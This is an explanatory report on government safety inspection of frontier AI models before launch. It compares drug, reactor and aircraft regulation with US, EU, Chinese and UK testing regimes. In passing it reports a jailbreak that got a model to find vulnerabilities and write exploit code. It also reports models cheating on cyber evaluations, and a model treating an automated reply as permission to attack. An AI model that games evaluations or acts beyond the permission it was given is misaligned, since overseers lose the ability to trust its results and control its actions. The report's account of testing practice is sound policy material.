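# Government safety inspection of advanced AI systems before launch

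## What is a final inspection before approval, and how does it work in other industries?

A final inspection before approval is a regulator's check of a finished product and the company behind it before the company may sell the product. Makers of medicines, nuclear reactors and airliners all face some version of it. The equivalent for artificial intelligence is a pre-launch inspection, a check by or for a government of a finished AI model, its records and its developer before the model's release. Most of the interest is in frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, because they may help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) already test some of these models before public release. None of the United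 States, the United Kingdom and the European Union has a general rule that developers must get approval before launch.

People who want the government to inspect advanced AI systems before launch tend to borrow the idea from older industries. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal obstacles to AI regulation in the United States, gives the American regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear power as examples. These agencies do less of their own testing than an outsider might expect, and much of their work is checking companies' documents.

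### Terms, and four kinds of arrangement

An inspection is an official examination of a product, its records and its maker to see whether they meet the rules. An audit is narrower, with the auditor tracing a claim or a set of figures back to the underlying evidence. In AI, an evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. One inspection can include both audits and evaluations. Approval is the decision that may follow, made by whoever has the legal power to grant it.

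Governments and companies combine these activities in four ways. Under an approval regime, it is illegal to launch a product until a regulator approves it. Mark and Scher describe a system of licences and certificates in which the company must first demonstrate safety through extensive testing, analysis and threat modelling (working out who could do harm with the product, and how). Under a notification regime, the developer must file information but may launch without a decision. The United States regulates dietary supplements roughly this way. A company that wants to sell a new ingredient generally has to notify the government 75 days ahead but doesn't need approval. In private certification, a non-government body tests a product or a management system against a published standard and issues a certificate, as Underwriters Laboratories has long done for electrical goods. In voluntary testing,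 a government body tests a product only if the developer agrees.

These arrangements differ in practice when the tester finds something bad. Under an approval regime, the developer must wait to launch. A regulator that has only been notified needs another legal power, such as a ban on unsafe goods, and must use it in time. A private certifier can refuse its certificate, but this hurts the company only if the certificate matters to customers, to insurers or under the law. A voluntary tester can tell the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to do.

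### How the US drug regulator inspects a plant

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may approve a drug only if, among other requirements, it finds the manufacturing methods, facilities and controls adequate to preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. The pre-approval inspection supports that finding. FDA had largely trusted companies' data until a scandal over generic drugs in the late 1980s, which led to these inspections. *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), FDA's instructions to its staff, contains the current procedure, in force since 10 August 2026. *FDA revises compliance guide on pre-approval inspections*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes the revision as a step towards risk-based decisions and away from relying only on site visits.

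The company first files a full application for a new drug or an abbreviated one for a generic. The section on chemistry, manufacturing and controls describes the formulation, process, test methods and results. The application also names the sites that will do the work. Inspectors will later compare the plant with what the application describes.

The FDA then decides whether to visit the site. A team of assessors considers how complex the product is, how well the company understands its process, whether the site has done this kind of work before, and the site's history of recalls, complaints and earlier inspections. The team also considers whether someone should confirm that the filed data are reliable. The assessors normally have 60 calendar days from receiving the application to either request an inspection or record a recommendation on the site without one. Instead of a visit, they can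 use inspection reports from trusted foreign regulators, a compulsory request for records, or a voluntary live video session with the company. If these settle the open questions, the FDA can skip the visit, even though this is a strict approval regime.

Inspections also don't have to be unannounced. When inspectors need to see the drug being made, the FDA notifies the plant so that it can adjust its schedule. For an original new drug application, the agency aims to give at least 60 days' notice. It keeps the right to inspect at any time during the review.

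#### The four objectives

Inspectors have four objectives. The first is to assess whether the company is ready for commercial manufacturing, which means it can control its process at full scale. They learn much of this from problems that arose during development, such as test results outside the limits, calibration failures and batches that varied for no known reason. The company should have recorded these problems, looked for their causes and fixed them. Inspectors examine this history and the scientific case for the proposed process on every visit. They also examine supplier checks, contamination controls and complaint handling where the risks call for it.

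On every visit, inspectors also check conformance to the application by comparing what they see on the processing lines and in the batch records with what the company filed. They take special care over the biobatch, the batch that the company used in studies of how the drug behaves in the body. If the biobatch came from a different recipe or process than the one proposed for sale, the study results may not apply to the product that patients will get. Inspectors use shipping records, equipment logs and stock counts to help establish where a batch came from.

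For the data integrity audit, inspectors choose key data sets, or pick at random from the filed data, and compare the summaries with laboratory notebooks and raw instrument output. The FDA distinguishes between two properties, a distinction that is useful in any industry. A figure has factual integrity when it matches the original record, as when the trace from a laboratory instrument yields exactly the purity value in the application. It has contextual integrity when the surrounding records support it, as when the complete run of samples from that session contains no failing results. If a company tests a sample five times and files only the one pass, it misleads the regulator even though the figure is accurate.

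The FDA gives its inspectors a list of warning signs that includes correction fluid on original records, backdated stability tests, repeated analysis of one sample without good reason, and the removal of particular lots from a study to avoid a failing result. Inspectors should also ask whether the site could have made the batches, or whether an undeclared "shadow factory" made them.

The last objective is to check commitment to quality in development, meaning whether management funds, staffs and follows a serious development programme. Inspectors cover this on a first visit and periodically afterwards. They may not cite a weakness in this area unless they can link it to a breach of the manufacturing rules, and the FDA mostly uses the information to plan future inspections.

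#### Observations, reply and decision

When the visit ends, inspectors write significant problems on a document called Form FDA 483 and discuss it with the company's senior management. The FDA explains in its FAQ that the form is neither a final agency determination that anyone broke the law nor a complete list of faults. Inspectors leave out anything whose significance is still unclear to them, and the company remains responsible for related problems they did not write down.

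The company does not have to reply. Hogan Lovells' *FDA issues guidance on responding to Form 483 observations*, a law firm's summary, gives 15 business days as the expected window and adds that the agency will not ordinarily delay action to read a late response. The FDA (2026) announced draft guidance on these replies in March because, it said, some companies had left out relevant data, some had sent far too much, and some had not dealt with the root cause, so staff struggled to work out what had changed at the plant.

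Within 20 business days of the end of the inspection, the FDA's inspection staff recommend approving the application or withholding approval. An assessor on the drug review side then makes the final recommendation about the site, using the inspection report, the form and the company's reply. The FDA gives its staff thirteen examples of grounds for withholding approval. They include misrepresented data, a process that differs significantly from the one used for the key clinical batches, and unreported failing results. Delaying, limiting or refusing the inspection is also a ground.

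The FDA will not withhold approval solely because the company has yet to finish validating its process at commercial scale. The company can finish that work after approval, but must do so before it distributes the drug.

An example in the FDA's instructions shows how assessors and inspectors work together. The assessors doubt a company's test methods and acceptance limits, and they tell the inspectors. At the plant, the inspectors find unsubmitted data on how the drug dissolves and record this on Form 483. The assessors use the extra data to request a revised dissolution standard in the application, without needing a government laboratory to run its own tests.

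If a company fails, the FDA sends it a complete response letter listing the deficiencies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the company can resubmit once it has addressed all of them, and the lighter class of resubmission starts a new two-month review. Inspectors may have to return before the FDA accepts that the company has corrected the deficiencies. A company that disputes the outcome can ask for a hearing on whether its new drug is approvable, under eCFR's *Refusal to approve an NDA*.

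### Reactors and aircraft

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets its criteria for passing much earlier. It can issue a combined licence, which lets a company build a reactor and, subject to conditions, operate it. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the company must perform, with acceptance criteria for each. By statute, these criteria must be necessary and sufficient to give reasonable assurance that the finished plant will conform to its licence and to the law. The commission must find that the criteria are met before the reactor operates, as the NRC explained in its public notice on Unit 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

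The NRC staff's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document* reports that the Vogtle licence began with 869 entries, 818 from the standard reactor design and 51 specific to the site. Licence amendments changed, merged or removed entries until 364 remained. The operator, Southern Nuclear, carried out the tests and sent the NRC a notice for each entry, and staff read every notice. The company had to summarise its method and its basis for claiming a pass, because staff would not accept a bare statement that a test had succeeded.

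The NRC acknowledges that reading a notice is only a review of paperwork. To check whether the company had done the work properly, inspectors independently verified the tests and results for a sample of the entries. They also compared some notices with their supporting files. Every day, an inspector stationed at the site read the company's own reports of faults. For four entries, new information materially changed the basis on which the company had declared them complete, and the company had to show that they still met the criteria.

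Southern Nuclear reported on 20 July 2023 that every entry was complete. NRC's *Finding That All Acceptance Criteria Are Met* (2023), a letter to the company, took effect on 28 July. The same day, the NRC (2023) authorised the company to load fuel and begin operating Vogtle 4, the second reactor to reach this stage under a combined licence. This took only eight days because NRC staff had been checking entries throughout construction, which left little for the end.

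The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design separately from its production. In the FAA definitions that Mark and Scher quote, type certification covers the design of the aircraft and its component parts, while production certification is permission to manufacture duplicates of an approved design. The expensive work of establishing that a design is safe happens once, and each aircraft built afterward is checked against that design.

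Unlike the other two agencies, the FAA delegates some of its work to manufacturers' own employees, as US law allows. Under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, these employees can review designs, witness tests and make findings of compliance on the agency's behalf. This gives the FAA access to expertise that it would struggle to hire, but it also means that some of the examiners work for the company that wants the certificate. The arrangement drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

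### What the final check adds

In all three industries, the company runs most of the tests. The final check confirms that the product about to ship is the one described in the application and that the submitted data are true and complete, which an official cannot establish from the application alone. It does not repeat the development programme. FDA inspectors, for example, collect samples only if the assessors asked for them or the inspectors have found a specific reason to. When the agency's laboratories test a sample, they do so mainly to verify a test method or authenticate the product.

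A company that does not know which data set the inspectors will pull has a reason to keep all of its records accurate, so even a short visit can improve records the inspectors never check. However, this kind of inspection is much better at catching false reports than bad tests. If a company runs a poorly chosen test on the right product and reports the result faithfully, the records will match and the plant will conform to the application. Someone else has to judge whether the test was good enough. At the FDA, the assessors who review the application do this. At the NRC, it happens largely when the commission settles the acceptance criteria.

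For AI, the first half of the check would confirm that the developer releases the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model at one point in its training) that testers examined, with the same safeguards around it. The second half would confirm that the developer reported all its relevant evaluation runs, much as a drug inspector checks for contextual integrity. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that stable outside access to a model lets others repeat an evaluation, and so prevents developers from publishing only the runs that suit them.

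### Where AI strains the model

#### No settled test standard

The inspectors at Vogtle had a list of 364 entries with written criteria. An inspector of a frontier model has no comparable list, and experts have not agreed on what a tester should be allowed to see. Charnock and colleagues found no common framework for describing testers' access. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign, calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

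The paper proposes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers can ask the model questions and read its outputs, but they receive minimal information about it. Grey-box access adds substantial documentation and a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives testers full access to the system, comprehensive information about it, and the right to train the model further.

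Testers with little access or little time are more likely to miss a dangerous capability, and they can also overestimate one. Testing time has often been short. In 2025, UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The FDA can withhold approval if a drug company restricts its inspectors, whereas an AI developer in a voluntary scheme can decide for itself how much to restrict testers. Even if everyone adopted the three levels, someone would still have to decide which test results should block a launch.

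#### A product that changes after launch

Drugs and reactors change after approval too, and their regulators have procedures for it. The FDA requires companies to report changes to certain elements of an approved application, which it calls "established conditions", and the reporting category depends on the risk. During a pre-approval inspection, FDA staff assess whether the company's system for managing changes will handle later ones properly. A reactor operator must follow the rules attached to its licence when changing the facility or procedures described in the safety analysis.

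An AI developer can change its product far more often. It can retrain the model, loosen a filter, or connect the model to new tools, sometimes within weeks of launch. Users also discover prompts and techniques that bring out abilities the original testers missed, so a model's known capability can rise while its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) stay the same. A regulator would have to specify which of these events reopens an approval. For testing, Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a step-change in capability could call for white-box access. But it may take an evaluation to tell which kind of update it is, and the developer usually runs the first evaluation.

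#### Weights that nobody can recall

A company can recall a drug that turns out to be harmful, and doctors can stop prescribing it. The operator of a faulty reactor can shut it down. Similarly, a developer that keeps its model on its own computers and sells access over the internet can switch the model off or restore an earlier version. Once the developer publishes the weights for download, it loses that power, because anyone with a copy can keep running the model, alter it, remove its safeguards and pass it on.

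Mark and Scher treat training, the release of weights and access through a developer's online service as separate points at which a government could require permission. This separation makes sense because a regulator that wrongly approves an online service can order the developer to withdraw it, but if the regulator wrongly approves the publication of weights, existing copies remain in use even if it stops further official downloads.

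## Which governments check AI models before launch, and can any of them approve a worldwide launch?

The United States, the European Union, China and the United Kingdom each have some way of checking AI models around the time of launch. China's comes closest to requiring approval, because in practice a company cannot open a chatbot to the Chinese public until the regulator has accepted its filing. The EU requires notification and has strong powers to back this up. The American and British testing schemes are voluntary. None of the four can approve a launch for the rest of the world. The United States came close to stopping one in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to switch off its newest model everywhere.

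### The American order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. An executive order directs how federal agencies use their existing powers, but it cannot create a licence that Congress has not authorised. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the agencies 60 days to design a way to examine new models before release.

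Section 3(a) requires a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models are covered, but must consult officials including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order.

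Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. The government's access lasts "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before public release. If a developer gives its model to banks and power companies first and to everyone else two months later, the government's access period ends before the banks get it. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer four days and still follow the wording. No agency has to approve the model when the period ends, and the developer does not have to wait for approval.

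Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't turn the framework into an approval regime, but section 5 preserves federal agencies' authority under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those laws against Anthropic ten days after the signing.

The White House completed the framework by its deadline of 1 August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed the framework was finished but gave no details of its contents. According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the framework itself is unclassified, but the benchmarks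 and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft.

Secrecy is easier to defend for the benchmarks than for the procedure, because developers can train a model to do well or badly on a test they have seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A developer that has not seen the framework can ask the government whether its model is covered, but has to plan its launch without knowing what happens next.

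The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that sensitive details about models held in federal systems could attract attackers.

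### The agreements with five developers

The United States also tests models under an older arrangement. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, having already renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release. They do not give CAISI the power to block a release.

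It is unclear how these agreements fit with the order. Section 3 puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. If a developer takes part in both schemes, one government body could therefore decide whether its model is covered while another tests it. The Congressional Research Service says the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

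CAISI is also a small organisation with unstable leadership. An Associated Press report from November, carried in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, put its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government had recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its director was hired and fired within days in April, his replacement resigned a few months later, and nobody had taken the post permanently since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politics could shape or mute the findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence.

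The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In June, Hsiao (2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do (*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Outsiders therefore have no regular way to learn what the American tests find.

This may change soon. On 4 October, Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, so its recommendations are due at the start of February 2027. A November bill in Congress would make NSA reviews compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

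### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked many requests about cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations for defensive work. Three days later, both were offline because of a government order.

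Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The export control directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore complied by shutting off both models for everyone worldwide. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

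Export control law normally restricts foreign sales of goods such as weapons parts and advanced chips. According to the law firm Steptoe, giving a foreign national abroad access to a controlled item is an export that needs a federal licence. American rules can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so they can apply to a foreign engineer working in San Francisco. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, described the directive as the first known American use of export control authority of this kind.

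#### What set it off

Anthropic says the directive came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak mattered. In its tests, less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the exploit demonstration. In its view, the jailbreak had only allowed routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked as a precaution. It argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers, because none can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak.

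Anthropic trained a new filter anyway, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. But the filter also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, found it unclear what the company had to do to satisfy officials. They also describe a wider feud in which the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after they disagreed over limits on military use of its models. It is hard to say how much that feud mattered. Published reasons from the government would help, as would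 a CAISI report on the safeguards.

#### Approval without an approval regime

The government controlled each stage of the models' return. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". His letter mentioned no change for Fable 5, which had the stronger safeguards. Four days later the government cleared Fable 5 too, and Lutnick wrote in a post that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). OpenAI, meanwhile, limited its new GPT-5.6 to a preview for partners approved by the US government. Wingrove and Metz reported that it did so at the administration's request.

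For a few weeks, two of the largest American developers needed something close to permission, although an order issued at the start of that month had disclaimed any such requirement. The arrangement had none of the usual parts of an approval regime. When the FDA turns down a drug, the company gets written reasons and can ask for a hearing, whereas Anthropic received a letter without details and negotiated an end to the requirement.

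Governments had also tested Fable 5 before it launched. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. This testing did not protect the launch, because a voluntary test ends without a decision, leaving the developer with nothing to rely on if another part of the same government changes its mind three days later.

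Anthropic has reached a similar conclusion. In its June statement, it supported giving government the power to block unsafe launches, provided that the process is set out in statute and is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. After the suspension, it promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised that its staff would work alongside the testers and that it would set aside computing power for them. It began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google because governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

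### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The strictest requirements for these models apply to those "with systemic risk", and the Act presumes a model is in this class once its training uses more than a set amount of computation. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Because companies plan large training runs well ahead, the notice can be due before the model is finished.

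The Act requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure it against theft, and report serious incidents. The developer must also keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act does not itself require a full safety file before launch.

The Code of Practice requires developers that sign its safety and security chapter to send the AI Office their general safety framework and, by the time they place a model on the market, a report on that model. The report covers the model's capabilities, the risks the developer found, the tests it ran, and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days after launch. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed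 only the safety and security chapter. A company that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

This is a notification regime because no EU official has to approve the report. Officials may receive it on the same day that customers receive the model.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models after launch. It can demand documents and, if these do not settle whether the developer complies, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. For these evaluations, it can require access to the model through the developer's online interface, or to the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall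 the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This gives the Commission more formal power over a model than any American agency has under Executive Order 14409. But the process has several steps, and a developer can keep selling the model during the early ones, so a harmful model could reach many people in that time.

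The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Once those rules apply, such a system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale, though in many cases the company carries out the assessment itself. A general-purpose model does not need this assessment merely because it is powerful.

### China

China's main rule is Article 17 of its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. A company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators have interpreted this broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots.

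The developer, or a contractor it hires, first tests the service against a national standard. The standard covers the training data, the safety of the model's answers, and whether the model refuses forbidden questions. Much of it concerns political and social content rather than risks such as hacking. The developer then files its assessment with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, with supporting material such as its blocked keywords and test questions. The provincial office examines the file and can test the service itself. If satisfied, it passes the case to the national regulator. A successful company receives a filing number, which it must display to users, and the regulator publishes lists of the services it has accepted. A company that only builds on someone else's filed model can generally use a lighter local registration.

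The Chinese word for this step, *bei'an*, usually means putting something on record rather than licensing it. China's older rules on recommendation algorithms work that way, with companies filing within ten working days after a service starts. For generative AI, officials can send an application back for changes, and the company waits for its filing number before opening to the public. The wait can last months because the measures set no fixed period for this review. A regulator can order an unfiled service to stop. China therefore has an approval regime in practice, as the term is used here, although the text of the rule describes a milder requirement.

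China's requirement applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China. It doesn't cover companies that develop a model for their own use or serve only customers abroad. Chinese officials could therefore delay a chatbot's launch in mainland China while a version of the same model was already running in other countries.

### The United Kingdom

The British government set up UK AISI after the first international AI safety summit in 2023. It tests models with their developers' permission, and the time and access it gets depend on what each developer agrees to. No statute requires a developer to submit a model, wait for the results or act on them.

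The institute has still played a large part in pre-launch testing, helped by a budget about eight times CAISI's. But the most important developers are American, so both the companies and the US government can cut off its access to models, as the US government did in September 2026.

The table compares the regimes. It lists American export controls separately because they let the government block access but involve no regular inspection.

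| Regime | Trigger | Legal force | Time allowed | Tester | Power to stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold, as judged by the NSA director | Voluntary | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Federal agencies; section 3 names no single tester | None under section 3 |
| US: CAISI agreements | A model from one of five developers | Voluntary | No fixed period announced | CAISI | None |
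| US: export controls | The Commerce Department decides to control a model | Binding | None; can take effect at once | No test required | Can bar foreign nationals, which in June 2026 led to a shutdown for everyone |
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | A model with systemic risk on the EU market | Act binding, code optional | Notice within two weeks; for signatories, a report by launch | The developer; the AI Office or its experts can evaluate | No prior approval; can later require restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU |
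| China: assessment and filing | A public service able to influence opinion | Binding | No fixed period; can take months | The developer or its contractor, then the regulator | Yes, in mainland China |
| UK: UK AISI | The developer agrees | Voluntary | By agreement | UK AISI | None |

### Can anyone approve a worldwide launch?

No government or international body can approve a worldwide launch. Each regulator's permission covers only its own territory, so a Chinese filing number gives a company no rights in France. A developer that wants to launch everywhere on the same day has to satisfy each binding regime separately or leave some countries out.

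The developer's home government can, however, stop a launch almost alone. The American directive of June 2026 reached users in every country because Anthropic is an American company that controls access to its models over the internet. According to am.ee's Estonian news report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, said that the suspension had affected customers in Britain as well as the United States and had raised the question of technological sovereignty. British users lost access to a model that their government's institute had helped to test, and Britain had no say in the decision.

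#### The dispute over who tests first

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites Politico's sources as saying that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official defended it by saying "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

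Testing second could leave UK AISI with a few days or no time at all, because developers are usually in a hurry and the American tests may take up most of the time before launch. The request was about the order of testing and did not formally rule out British tests, but both schemes are voluntary, so UK AISI has no legal means of insisting on them.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had since backed down and that American developers could again give Britain early access. Reuters relayed the story, which The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the reversal rests on one newspaper's account. The administration could also undo it through the same informal channel.

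#### Mutual recognition

Some other industries avoid repeating every check in every country through mutual recognition, in which one regulator agrees to accept another's inspection or certificate in place of its own. The United States and the EU do this for inspections of medicine factories, though the FDA still decides for itself whether to approve the drug.

Aviation goes further, because countries accept each other's certificates of airworthiness under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, as long as the certifying country meets minimum international standards. A United Nations agency writes the standards, and national authorities certify the aircraft. This system depends on countries trusting each other's regulators, and that trust can disappear quickly. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China and many other countries grounded the aircraft before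 the US Federal Aviation Administration did, and European regulators carried out their own review before letting it fly again.

The weaker form of recognition looks possible for AI. CAISI's predecessor and UK AISI jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024, so each has some experience of the other's work. If they agreed on a common record of what the testers saw and did, one country could accept the other's results and test for different risks itself.

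Accepting another country's decision would be much harder. Britain cannot confirm that a model falls below an American threshold unless the United States discloses the threshold. A Chinese finding that a chatbot handles political questions as Beijing requires would be of little use to the United States. Of the four, only China currently issues a decision before launch that another government could recognise. Voluntary tests and EU filings produce evidence, which two governments can interpret differently.

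#### Proposals for an international certifier

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI met international standards, much as international bodies audit countries' aviation safety. National regulators would still supervise the companies. Members would enforce the system by refusing goods that used AI from uncertified countries and by withholding AI inputs, such as specialised chips, from those countries.

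This design is easier for governments to accept because foreign officials would not have to inspect a company's servers for every launch. However, the organisation would never approve individual models. A worldwide launch would depend on one national approval that other members trusted, and most of the relevant countries would first have to create an approval regime.

OpenAI's leaders made a more intrusive proposal the same year, suggesting that the most advanced projects might eventually need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with authority to inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. A body with those powers could in effect approve or refuse a worldwide launch. The comparison with nuclear power is a bit misleading, though, because the agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, while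 national regulators such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decide whether a reactor may operate.

No country has signed a treaty to create either proposed body, and both would need the participation of the United States, where several of the leading developers are based. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Anthropic hopes to start with a standard shared among companies instead. It is drafting one for jailbreaks with other companies, and thinks this could offer the beginnings of a template for global coordination.

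## What do government testers do with the model?

A government test of an AI model begins with an agreement on access and ends with a report to the developer. In between, the testers choose tasks, try to get the model's best performance on them, and score the results. UK AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took four days in November 2026.

### One model's test, step by step

The developer can decline, so the two sides first agree on what the testers will get, for how long, and how they will keep it secure. Before launching the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to outside testers for their riskier evaluations.

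The developer then supplies a checkpoint. UK AISI spent 10 to 13 November testing an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra that lacked the usual protections against cyber misuse, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The testers ran it on Zero Energy, their newest cyber range, which is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into.

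Zero Energy is fairly easy to score because the model either takes control of the target systems or doesn't. Testers still need to read the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did, because a model can pass without showing the skill the task was meant to measure, for example by finding the answer in a leftover file. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

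Testers tell the developer what they found, and sometimes tell the public later. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of the end of testing, and rated it "Critical" for cyber capability on its own risk scale. UK AISI published its results on 1 December, roughly two weeks after the launch, and said the results supported this rating.

### What each kind of access allows

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access, from black-box to white-box. These levels combine several permissions that a developer can grant separately, and each permission changes what a tester can conclude.

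A tester who can use only the public interface has the same access as any customer. If the model gives a dangerous answer, customers can get that answer too. If it refuses, the tester can't tell whether the model could have answered.

Testing a version without safeguards helps to separate those two possibilities. Some safeguards are classifiers, which are filters that scan a conversation and block dangerous material. A developer can switch these off for a tester. Refusal training is harder to remove because it changes the model's weights, so the developer has to supply a different version of the model. Results from a model without safeguards measure its underlying ability rather than what the public could get from the released product.

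Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading this text helps testers work out why a model did something. In one UK AISI simulation, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to attack and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). From its actions alone, a tester might have concluded that the model had misunderstood the reply. However, the reasoning text can be incomplete or misleading, so it is evidence of what caused the behaviour but not proof.

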